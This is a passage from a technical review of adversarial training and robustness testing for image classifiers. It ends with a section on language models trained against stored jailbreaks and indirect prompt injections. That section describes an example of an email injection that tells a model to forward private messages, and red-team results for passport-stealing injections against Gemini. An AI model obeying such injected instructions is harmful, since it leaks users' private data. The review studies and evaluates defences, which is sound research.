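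TI-DIM also worked against other defences. Against the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, its success rate was 82.6 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for FGSM from the four sources. Its success rate averaged 82 per cent over eight defences.

### Favouring gradients through skip connections

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, changed how the attacker computes the gradient inside the source network. A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which adds a correction f to its input and passes on the result:

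$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

The plain z_i term is the skip connection. On the way back from the loss to the pixels, each block multiplies the gradient by one, for the skip connection, plus the derivative of f. The skip gradient method, or SGM, shrinks the second part by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_L} \prod_{i=0}^{L-1} \left(1 + \gamma\, \frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right) \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

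With three blocks and γ = 0.5, a route through all three skip connections keeps its full weight, while a route through all three corrections keeps an eighth of its weight. The attacker then takes ordinary PGD steps with the altered gradient, which takes no extra computation.

The idea came from a small experiment on an 18-layer ResNet. When the gradient bypassed the corrections in the last two blocks, the success rate of attacks transferred to VGG19, a different kind of network, rose from 52.5 to 62.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry more of the simple, low-level information that different networks share.

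In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper reporting that the best attack to date, from Wu and colleagues, reduced the accuracy of the paper's most robust ImageNet model to 22 per cent at a budget of 16. Wu and colleagues needed smoothing as well as SGM to get that result. With a 34-layer ResNet, a 152-layer ResNet and a 201-layer DenseNet (another design with many skip connections) as sources, SGM alone succeeded 51.2 per cent of the time, smoothing alone 66.2 per cent, and the two together 77.8 per cent.

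TI-DIM had reached a 78.0 per cent success rate a year earlier, so the 22 per cent accuracy was not a new low. But one of TI-DIM's four source models had the same architecture as the target, unlike any of the three that Wu and colleagues used.

Four papers report different success rates for multi-source MI-FGSM against this same network: 15.8, 23.3, 32.8 and 39.3 per cent. They used different sources, images and numbers of steps, and one used a budget of 15, so a developer can compare attacks within one of these papers but not reliably between them.

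The April 2020 note also says that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness to these attacks. Wu and colleagues' figures for the ordinary and ensemble-trained versions of Inception ResNet v2 support this for most attacks, but not for smoothing. The table gives success rates in per cent from the same three sources.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Ensemble-trained network |
|---|---|---|
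| PGD | 53.9 | 23.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| Random resizing, no momentum | 81.1 | 46.4 |
| Smoothing (TI) | 56.8 | 66.2 |

Smoothed attacks fooled the defended network more often than the undefended one. This may be partly because the attacks took 20 steps against the defended network and only 10 against the undefended one. An attacker who knew which network was the target would choose a different attack for each. The best combination against the undefended network, random resizing with SGM, succeeded 88.3 per cent of the time, while the best one against the defended network succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time. By that comparison, the training still lowered the attacker's success rate by about 10 percentage points.

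These results do not condemn all training on precomputed attacks, since PubDef, with its more varied sources, resisted many of these methods.

### Do defended networks look at different parts of the image?

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* proposes that earlier attacks transferred poorly to defended networks because these rely on different parts of the image than ordinary networks do. An attack computed on an ordinary network would then disturb regions that the defended one hardly uses. The evidence is heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each network's answer. The maps of three ordinary networks look alike, and those of four defended networks differ from them.

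This is weak support, because the paper does not measure whether attacks transfer better between networks with more similar maps. Smoothing also seems a poor remedy for the supposed problem, since a shift of seven pixels in a 299-pixel image would rarely move a perturbation from one object part to another.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, but on a different pair of groups. They took 1,000 images and used random noise to mask the regions that mattered most to an 18-layer ResNet. As they masked more, accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent on other convolutional networks but by no more than 10 per cent on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with each other. Transformers may rely on other regions, or they may cope better with missing ones. Either way, we can infer little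 from the test about Tramèr and colleagues' networks, which are convolutional and have the same architectures as their undefended counterparts.

A simpler explanation is the texture of the perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues trained their networks on unsmoothed single-step attacks, which tend to look like fine speckle, so the networks may have learned to resist speckle and little else. This would explain why smoothing helped attacks so much against these networks and so little against ordinary ones. A direct test would be to add smoothed attacks to the training set and check whether TI's advantage disappears.

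### Results from 2025 and 2026

Attackers can now do well with a single ordinary source model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, look for perturbations that keep the loss high throughout a neighbourhood, reasoning that an isolated peak is more likely to be specific to one network. At each of ten steps, their attack picks 20 random points near the current image, computes four gradients around each, and combines them, for a total of 800 gradients per image, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

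The table compares its success rates against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 with those of TI-DIM. Both papers used the 1,000 competition images, a budget of 16 and ten steps.

| Source | TI-DIM (2019) | Zhang and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| Inception v4 | 38.7 | 57.1 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 59.5 | 71.6 |

The 2025 attack achieved this without resizing or smoothing. Much of its strength comes from averaging. When Zhang and colleagues removed their own additions and kept only momentum and the average over 20 random points, the success rate from Inception v3 was still 43.2 per cent. In the 2019 paper, plain MI-FGSM from the same source had a success rate of 9.5 per cent. Adding input transformations such as random resizing made the 2025 attack stronger still. From a 50-layer ResNet, the combinations averaged more than 60 per cent against this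 target, compared with less than 35 per cent for the transformations alone.

Zou and colleagues used a budget of only 8 and four small source models: two vision transformers, an 18-layer ResNet and Inception v3. Their attack computes some gradients on the full image and others on a copy in which noise hides the regions the source model relies on most. Combined with momentum and random resizing, it fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks 66.2 and 66.3 per cent of the time, and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 68.9 per cent of the time.

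A plain joint attack on the same four sources, also with momentum and resizing, succeeded 49.3, 48.9 and 56.3 per cent of the time. Mixing transformers with convolutional networks may therefore explain much of the result. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the Inception ResNet v2 was the easiest of the three models to fool here but the hardest in all the earlier tests of these attacks.

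The widest comparison comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, who reviewed more than 100 transferred attacks and tested them under common settings. They used a 50-layer ResNet as the source in most tests, with ten steps and a budget of 16. Their targets did not include Tramèr and colleagues' networks, but they did include five other defences:

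- a network with adversarial training
- Liao and colleagues' denoiser from 2017
- randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer
- NRP, a network that learns to remove perturbations
- DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator

The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Denoiser | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
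|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| DIM | 41.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| TI | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

MEF is another attack that looks for neighbourhoods with a high loss, and OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations.

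The success rate counts every misclassified image, including those the defence would have got wrong without an attack. Such images probably account for most of the 39.7 per cent for the adversarially trained network, since I-FGSM transfers so poorly. If so, the methods of 2017 to 2019 added at most about two points of error to that network, and OPS added about 21. The denoiser and DiffPure have low error under I-FGSM and very high error under OPS, so a developer who tested them only with older attacks would badly overestimate their robustness.

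TI did better than DIM against the two defences that add noise, randomised smoothing and DiffPure, and worse against the denoiser. None of the older attacks was the strongest against every defence, and newer attacks are not necessarily better. Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based methods did worse than the earlier VMI-FGSM, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. One of the later methods, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3 per cent over all targets, compared with 38.3 per cent for MI-FGSM.

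### A minimum test suite

Running the main attacks takes much less computation than the training. The suite below uses four held-out sources: a ResNet, a DenseNet, a vision transformer, and an ordinary network with the defended network's architecture. Each attack averages the sources' scores, and the settings assume a budget of 16.

| Attack | Settings | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step of 16 | 4 |
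| MI-FGSM | 10 steps of 1.6, μ = 1 | 40 |
| DIM | the same, with p = 0.7 | 40 |
| TI-DIM, small kernel | the same, 7 by 7 | 40 |
| TI-DIM, large kernel | the same, 15 by 15 | 40 |
| TI with SGM, on the ResNet and DenseNet only | 20 steps of 2, γ = 0.2 for the ResNet and 0.5 for the DenseNet | 40 |
| TI-DIM with a defended fifth source | 10 steps of 1.6, 15 by 15 | 50 |
| MI-FGSM, averaged over 20 nearby points | 10 steps of 1.6 | 800 |

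The two kernel sizes are the ones the TI paper used against ordinary and defended networks. The fifth source is there because attacks from defended networks often transfer better to other defended networks.

The whole suite takes 1,054 gradients per image, or about 1.05 million for 1,000 test images, and the last attack accounts for three quarters of them. The total is less than one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. With 1,000 test images, a success rate near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so detecting small differences between defences requires more images.

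The developer should first record which unaltered images the network classifies correctly. They should then report the all-or-nothing score and, for each attack, the error on all images and the success rate on the images the network originally classified correctly. Repeating the tests at budgets of 4 and 8 shows whether the defence withstands fainter changes.

The suite should also include at least one recent attack. Wang and colleagues' public code, TransferAttack, covers the methods in their benchmark. OPS is a sensible first choice because of its results against all five defences.

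## Testing with access to the model's weights

Training on precomputed attacks usually gives little protection against an attacker who has the network's weights and can compute new attacks after training has ended. Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained ImageNet networks misclassify almost every image under a multi-step white-box attack, and Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser fails completely at a perturbation budget of only 4.

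### Why a low loss on stored attacks is not enough

A stored attack is a single point within the budget around an image, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst-case loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{stored}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training on stored attacks lowers the loss on those attacks, but it does not necessarily lower the worst-case loss within the perturbation budget. The worst perturbation depends on the weights θ, so it can change during training while the stored one stays fixed. Online adversarial training accounts for this by recomputing the attack as the weights change.

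An example with two-pixel images shows the problem. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The cat image is (100, 100), the dog image is (60, 120), and the static model's score is x₁ + x₂ − 190. FGSM with a budget of 16 subtracts 16 from each of the cat's pixels and adds 16 to each of the dog's. The stored attacks are therefore (84, 84) and (76, 136), and the static model misclassifies both.

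A developer now trains a new model on the two originals and the two stored attacks. The table compares two models that this training could produce.

| Image | Static model: x₁ + x₂ − 190 | Model A: x₁ − x₂ + 30 | Model B: x₁ − 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, original | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Cat, stored attack | −22 | 30 | 4 |
| Cat, worst change within budget | −22 | −2 | 4 |
| Dog, original | −10 | −30 | −20 |
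| Dog, stored attack | 22 | −30 | −4 |
| Dog, worst change within budget | 22 | 2 | −4 |

The stored attacks have no effect on model A, because moving both pixels by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. An attacker who has model A's weights can instead lower the cat's first pixel and raise its second. This changes the image to (84, 116) and the score to −2, so model A answers "dog". Model B still answers correctly after any change within the budget.

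Training on the stored set would still favour model A, which has a lower loss because it gives all four training images larger scores in the right direction. Online training would compute (84, 116) as soon as the new model came close to model A, and so would favour model B.

For linear models, the size of the error has a simple formula. Let v be the static model's weights and w the new model's. The worst perturbation moves the new model's score by ε∑|wᵢ| in the wrong direction, whereas the stored one moves it by ε∑wᵢ·sign(vᵢ). If no vᵢ is zero, the difference is

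$$2\epsilon \sum_{i:\; w_i v_i < 0} |w_i|$$

The sum covers the pixels that push the two models' scores in opposite directions. For Model A and the static model, this is the second pixel, whose weight in Model A has size 1, so the stored attack understates the damage by 32. The stored attack leaves Model A's score at 30, but an attack computed from Model A's own weights lowers it to −2.

Storing more attacks helps only up to a point. A linear model's worst case always lies at a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel has moved by the full budget. Two pixels give four corners, but a colour photograph 299 pixels square gives 2 to the power of 268,203, and a few static models supply only a few of them. Networks trained for the same task tend to share some harmful directions, so attacks transfer between them and stored attacks help against transferred ones. An attacker with the weights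 can look for directions that the networks do not share.

### White-box results on ImageNet

Ensemble adversarial training also includes some attacks on the network being trained, but these take only one gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues reported that their networks did about as badly against stronger white-box attacks as the one trained only on its own single-step attacks, but they did not give the numbers. They argued that these stronger attacks matter to a defence against black-box attackers only if they transfer reliably.

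*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports results for an ensemble-trained Inception v3. This appears to be the version with three static models, since its reported accuracy under transferred attacks, 66.6 per cent, is the same. The table gives white-box accuracy in per cent on the ImageNet validation images.

| Training | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 4.4 |
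| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Own single-step attacks only | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Online PGD | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Each figure is the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tried. These included one-step and multi-step methods, with budgets of up to 16 and at most 10 steps. All were targeted. Untargeted attacks are easier and would probably have lowered the figures further.

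According to the paper's abstract, logit pairing raised white-box accuracy "from 1.5% to 27.9%". The lower figure is for Kurakin and colleagues' single-step network; the network trained with ensemble adversarial training scored 1.3%. On top-5 accuracy, the ensemble-trained network scored higher than the single-step one, so neither of these two methods has a consistent lead, and neither provides useful protection.

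Kurakin and colleagues had already published the same figures, 0.7 and 1.5 per cent, for Iter-LL. Kannan and colleagues may have copied them, in which case the rows do not all come from the same test, but this hardly matters when the accuracies are so close to zero.

Online PGD training did little better, at 3.9 per cent, although Kannan and colleagues used 53 machines with one graphics card each for about six days. Against the strongest transferred attack they tested, the PGD-trained network scored 36.5 per cent and the ensemble-trained network scored 47.1 per cent. In early 2018, training on attacks from static models still looked like the better choice for a developer who could keep the weights secret. Without that secrecy, logit pairing was the only method in the table that seemed to work.

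### What became of logit pairing

Logits are the scores a classifier computes just before converting them to probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network on clean images x and multi-step attacks x̃ computed on the current network, and penalises differences between their logits:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \big\|_2^2$$

J is the ordinary adversarial training loss, m is the number of image pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to teach the network that an attacked image resembles one particular clean image, information that the class label alone does not provide.

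The improvement lasted only a few months. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network trained with logit pairing under the conditions Kannan and colleagues had specified, and reduced its accuracy under targeted attack to 0.6 per cent. Wiyatno and colleagues explain in their review that logit pairing had made the loss surface bumpier, and that PGD succeeded once it had enough steps. This is a form of gradient masking. The original tests had stopped after 10 steps, too early for the attack to get past the bumps.

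Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two departures from Mądry and colleagues' training method that might explain the weakness. Kannan and colleagues included clean images as well as attacked ones in the loss, and they trained on targeted attacks, which do not directly maximize the loss on the true label. Ensemble adversarial training shares both features.

Kannan and colleagues also proposed logit squeezing, which penalises large logits and uses no adversarial examples. On MNIST, it reached 86.4 per cent accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 93.2 per cent for online PGD training. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that logit squeezing and a related method that pairs random clean images mainly obstruct the attacker's gradient search without making the network truly robust.

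### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

Liao and colleagues' "white-box" test of their denoiser D used attacks that follow the gradient of the classifier f alone. But the finished system computes f(D(x)), and an attacker who has both sets of weights can differentiate through both networks:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x)), y\big) = J_D(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = D(x)}$$

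J_D(x) describes how each pixel of the cleaned image changes with each pixel of the input. Standard software computes the product automatically because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no random steps.

Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD on the combined system, using the code and weights that Liao and colleagues had released. At a budget of 4, accuracy fell to 0 per cent, and targeted attacks produced the chosen label every time.

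Liao and colleagues called their test attacks "oblivious", a term Carlini and a co-author had introduced for an attacker who does not know that a defence exists. Athalye and Carlini replied that the category was meant to describe an extremely weak attacker, so that a defence's failure against one would be especially damning. Passing such a test is little evidence that a defence is robust, because even a black-box attacker may know the method and lack only its exact parameters.

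### Stored and online attacks compared

The ensemble-trained ImageNet networks also trained on single-step attacks, so their results do not isolate the effect of storing the attacks. Rivas and Frank came closer to isolating it with their census models, which failed at the largest budget after training on stored PGD attacks but did not fail after online training.

The failure begins at much smaller budgets. Rivas and Frank let the attacker change six numerical fields, such as age and hours worked, and measured the budget in standard deviations of each field. The table shows the neural network's balanced accuracy in per cent under PGD attacks computed with its own weights.

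| Training | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 68.6 |
| Stored PGD copies | 34.1 | 13.2 |
| Online PGD | 76.6 | 75.6 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the attacker was reversing the answers of the network trained on stored copies, not just making them random. The network's rankings show this more clearly. On clean records, it scored a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner 91 per cent of the time, but at a budget of 0.3 it did so 2 per cent of the time.

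Logistic regression failed less badly. At a budget of 0.1, it scored 55.0 per cent after training on stored copies, compared with 73.1 per cent after ordinary training and 73.3 per cent after online training. Rivas and Frank kept only average results for the models trained on stored copies, so the variation between runs is unknown.

*Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that part of the benefit survived a new attack. The attack uses an image generator to redraw a picture in up to 50 small steps, changing its colours, textures and sometimes shapes to raise the classifier's loss. It has no limit on how much the pixels can change, but it stops if a group of large pre-trained models no longer recognises the original class.

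Generating these images took so long that the researchers made only one altered copy of each CIFAR-10 training image, using an ordinary network. They trained a second network on the stored copies, then generated new test images against each network. They report accuracy on altered images as a share of clean accuracy. The table converts these shares back to accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Network trained on stored copies |
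|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4 | 87.4 |
| Altered to fool the ordinary network | 55.1 | 77.9 |
| Altered to fool the network trained on stored copies | 55.3 | 68.7 |

Against the kind of attack it had trained on, the second network was 22.8 points more accurate than the ordinary one. The lead shrank to 13.6 points when each network faced an attack computed on its own weights, so about 60 per cent of the apparent gain was real, at least against this attack. Clean accuracy fell by 8 points.

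The result may have been milder than Rivas and Frank's partly because the generator and the other models' veto restrict the attacker to natural-looking changes, which may vary less between networks than pixel noise does. Zhang and colleagues also drew on a training method designed to learn more from a small number of altered images, which may have helped. They did not train a network online on the same kind of attack, so it is unclear how much more robust online training would have made it.

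### Fixed datasets made from a robust network

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a fixed dataset that produced white-box robustness, although the dataset did not consist of stored attacks.

They began with a CIFAR-10 network that had already undergone online adversarial training. Let g(x) be the list of features this network computes just before its final layer. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image z and changed its pixels until the robust network's features for it nearly matched those for x:

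$$x_R \approx \arg\min_{z} \big\| g(z) - g(x) \big\|_2$$

They gave the result the label of x and repeated this for the whole training set. They then trained a new network on these images without adversarial examples. It classified about 85 per cent of clean test images correctly. Under white-box PGD with a limit of 0.25 on the total size of the change (the L2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1), it classified nearly half correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for an ordinary network and more than 80 per cent for the original robust network. At a limit of 0.5, the new network's accuracy dropped to about a fifth.

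The difference lies in what the fixed images contain. A stored attack adds a misleading pattern to an image but leaves all the original's fragile patterns for the new network to learn. In the two-pixel example, model A can still use the second pixel of the stored images. Ilyas and colleagues' procedure keeps mainly the patterns that a robust network uses, so the new network has fewer fragile ones to learn. If the second pixel carried no information about the label, training would not favor model A over model B.

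In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) later re-examined the result and concluded that ordinary training on a suitable dataset produces robustness less easily than researchers had thought. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained in the ordinary way on robust features were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. The original test may therefore have been too weak and overstated the gain.

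The method would not save much computation for a first network, because the developer has to train a robust network online before building the dataset. At best, it passes on part of that network's robustness to later ones.

### What replaced the method on ImageNet

Late in 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues showed that online multi-step training could work on ImageNet after all. At a budget of 16, their network with built-in denoising scored 55.7 per cent under 10 steps of targeted white-box PGD, compared with the 27.9 per cent claimed for logit pairing on the same test. After 2,000 steps, it still scored 42.6 per cent. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that such training had superseded their own results and called it the state of the art against both white-box and black-box attacks.

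Researchers now usually test ImageNet networks at a budget of 4, a quarter of the one that Tramèr and colleagues used. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) uses four networks trained online with three-step PGD at that budget and tested with both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the 30 defended ImageNet networks on the RobustBench ranking. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4 averaged 46.7 per cent and ranged from 26 to 64 per cent. The 64 per cent maximum is uncertain, because Bunzel gives the same maximum for CIFAR-10 in a chart caption but mentions a CIFAR-10 network with 75.3 per cent accuracy in the text.

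The highest published accuracy is at least about 71 per cent, which Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), also at a budget of 4 and under AutoAttack. They used online adversarial training to train a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on a very large collection of web images. Much of the progress since 2018 has thus come from larger models and more data, but accuracy is also higher at this budget than it would be at 16.

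White-box robustness still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each of the 30 networks with an ordinary one of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points. Only one or a few were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. Some of the ordinary networks were trained with older recipes, so the loss relative to the best available training may be larger. Tramèr and colleagues' networks lost about two points or less, but gained no protection against an attacker with the weights.

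### Checks for false robustness

A developer should first repeat the training attack on the finished network, with the same budget and number of steps. This needs no new method, and it would have immediately exposed the failure of Rivas and Frank's stored copies. If the network is much less accurate on the new attacks than on the stored ones, it has learned to resist the stored images more than attacks in general.

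The network may seem to withstand the new attack only because the attack didn't work properly. The table lists comparisons that can reveal this, most of them from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

| Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| One step and many steps | The single-step attack fools the network more often |
| White-box and transferred attacks | The transferred attack fools the network more often |
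| Small and large budgets | Accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows |
| PGD and random changes | Random changes fool the network on images where PGD fails |
| Few and many steps | Accuracy is still falling when the test stops |

An attacker with the weights can use any transferred attack, any random change and any perturbation allowed by a smaller budget, so a white-box attack that does worse than one of these has failed to find a stronger perturbation that was available to it. With a budget of 128, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, which is 0.1 per cent for ImageNet's thousand classes.

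Logit pairing shows why the number of steps matters. A developer should keep adding steps until accuracy levels off and try several step sizes. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends searching over PGD's settings and restarting it from many random points. Running 100 steps from each of 10 starting points on 1,000 images takes a million gradient computations, fewer than training takes for one pass through the ImageNet training set. Plotting the loss around a few images, as Engstrom and colleagues did, can also reveal bumps that stop the search early.

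The attack must pass through every part of the defence. Some defences, such as Pixel Deflection, include steps without a useful gradient. Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones before denoising the image. Athalye and Carlini substituted an approximate gradient for that step and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero at a budget of 4. Because the defence was random, they counted a targeted attack as successful only if it produced the chosen label in nine runs out of ten. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

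AutoAttack is a good final test because it needs no tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the query-based Square attack, which is less affected by gradient masking because it uses no gradients. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) recommends such combined tests because training on one kind of attack can make a network overfit to it. AutoAttack does not adapt to unusual defences, so a system that does more than run a single ordinary classifier should also be tested with an attack designed for it.

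## Language models trained on fixed sets of attack prompts

Developers of language models also have to choose between stored and online attacks. Many fine-tune a model to refuse or ignore hostile prompts that they generated beforehand, often against another model. In recent studies, models trained this way resist old prompts well, but their resistance to new ones ranges from almost none to fairly good.

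The prompts come from two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get harmful help that the model should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else hides an instruction in material that the model reads for the user. For example, an attacker might send the user an email with an instruction for the model to forward the user's private messages. The attack succeeds if the model obeys when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

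### Why attack prompts take so long to find

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how to change those numbers, but an attacker can submit only real tokens. Suppose a model represents three words by the numbers 1, 4 and 9, and the gradient at 4 points towards higher numbers. An attack on an image could move to 5, but no word has that number, and the nearest word is still the original. The next word up is at 9, which may be too far away for the gradient to be reliable.

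Text also has no natural perturbation budget. An attacker can rewrite a whole request as long as it still asks for the same thing, so the trainer has no small, well-defined region to search.

Checking whether an attack worked is also harder for language models than for image classifiers, because a classifier's answer can be compared with the label, while deciding whether a written response obeys a hostile instruction takes judgment. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a benchmark's official test wrongly counted 67 of 1,024 responses as successful attacks. The test looks for a telltale word in the response, so it would match "cat" in "indicate", for instance. They instead required nine separate verdicts from three language models to agree, which removed all 67 errors but added model calls.

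These difficulties make online training slow. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MixAT* that attacking 240 prompts with GCG, which uses gradients to choose tokens to add to a request, would take six days on one graphics card, or 36 minutes per prompt. According to Chen and colleagues, even the fastest gradient-based attacks take about a minute.

Chen and colleagues searched for injections without using gradients. One language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and another model scores the responses and suggests improvements. They made 240 attempts for each of 19,157 training examples, or about 4.6 million in all. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 graphics cards, or 288 card-hours. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than three times as large, on the stored results in 56 card-hours.

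### Gemini and attacks on earlier versions

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 partly on stored prompt injections (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The team ran three automated attacks to find injections that worked, then had a language model adapt these into many thousands more. To get a safe response to each one, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses that ignored the injection and carried out the user's request.

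They first tested the finished model, Gemini 2.5, on 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools absent from the training set, so the model had not simply memorised how to protect particular tools.

They then ran the three attacks from scratch on Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor-Critic search for persuasive wording, while Beam Search adds random tokens. None of them uses the model's weights, but Actor-Critic and Beam Search need its output probabilities. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of the best injection from each search at stealing a passport number. The training set included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

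| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

Training seems to have almost stopped the random-token attack but left the model vulnerable to well-worded attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent, so the "47% reduction" that Shi and colleagues report is in percentage points. They acknowledge that testing only on old attacks would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

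The contrast between 18 and 94.6 per cent exaggerates the effect of renewing the attacks, because the first figure covers a large set of stored prompts and the second is for the best injection on one task. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability offset some of the protection, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's.

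On the calendar task, a simple warning reduced TAP's success rate more than the training did. When Shi and colleagues added an instruction after the untrusted text telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, the rate fell to 10.8 per cent. With the same warning, Gemini 2.5's rate was 6.2 per cent. However, the warning would interfere when a user wants the model to share private information with someone they trust.

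Old attacks are still worth running. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each, and in 8 of the 24 comparisons the old injections worked better than new ones optimised against the defence. They suspect that something like gradient masking is the cause.

### Stored attacks from a smaller model

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on stored injections that they had optimised against Llama 3.1 8B. This training made Qwen much better protected against new attacks. Each of the 19,157 examples contains a prompt with an injection, a good response that ignores the injection and a bad response that follows it.

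They compared this training with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that uses simple injections built from a fixed template. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on Qwen3.6-27B. The first row covers six fixed templates, and the others cover new attacks on the finished models. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

| Attack | No defence | Template training | Stored attacks, same loss | Stored attacks, new loss |
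|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 98.9 | 2.9 | – | 1.8 |
| Genetic, 800 attempts | 100 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| TAP, 800 attempts | 100 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Chen and colleagues had used none of the three new attack methods to build the training set. The Genetic attack is their version of one from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). That paper found that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. PISmith trains a new attacking model for each defended model.

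Template training failed almost completely against these attacks. Stronger stored injections helped, but on the Genetic attack the change of loss mattered more. Both losses have the form

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{inj})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x_{ref})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{inj})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x_{ref})}\right)$$

Here y_w is the good response, y_l is the bad one, and x_inj is the prompt with the injection. The probabilities π_θ come from the model in training, and π_0 from the original model. σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1.

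The usual loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gives the original model the injected prompt (x_ref = x_inj). This keeps the new model close to the original model, which may already follow the injection. The new loss, SecPO, gives the original model the clean prompt instead.

The change puts more weight on injections that worked. At the start of training, the new and original models are identical, so DPO gives every example a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose an injection raised the log of the ratio of the bad response's probability to the good response's by 20 in the original model. SecPO gives this example a weight of σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. An injection that had no effect on the original model keeps a weight of 0.5.

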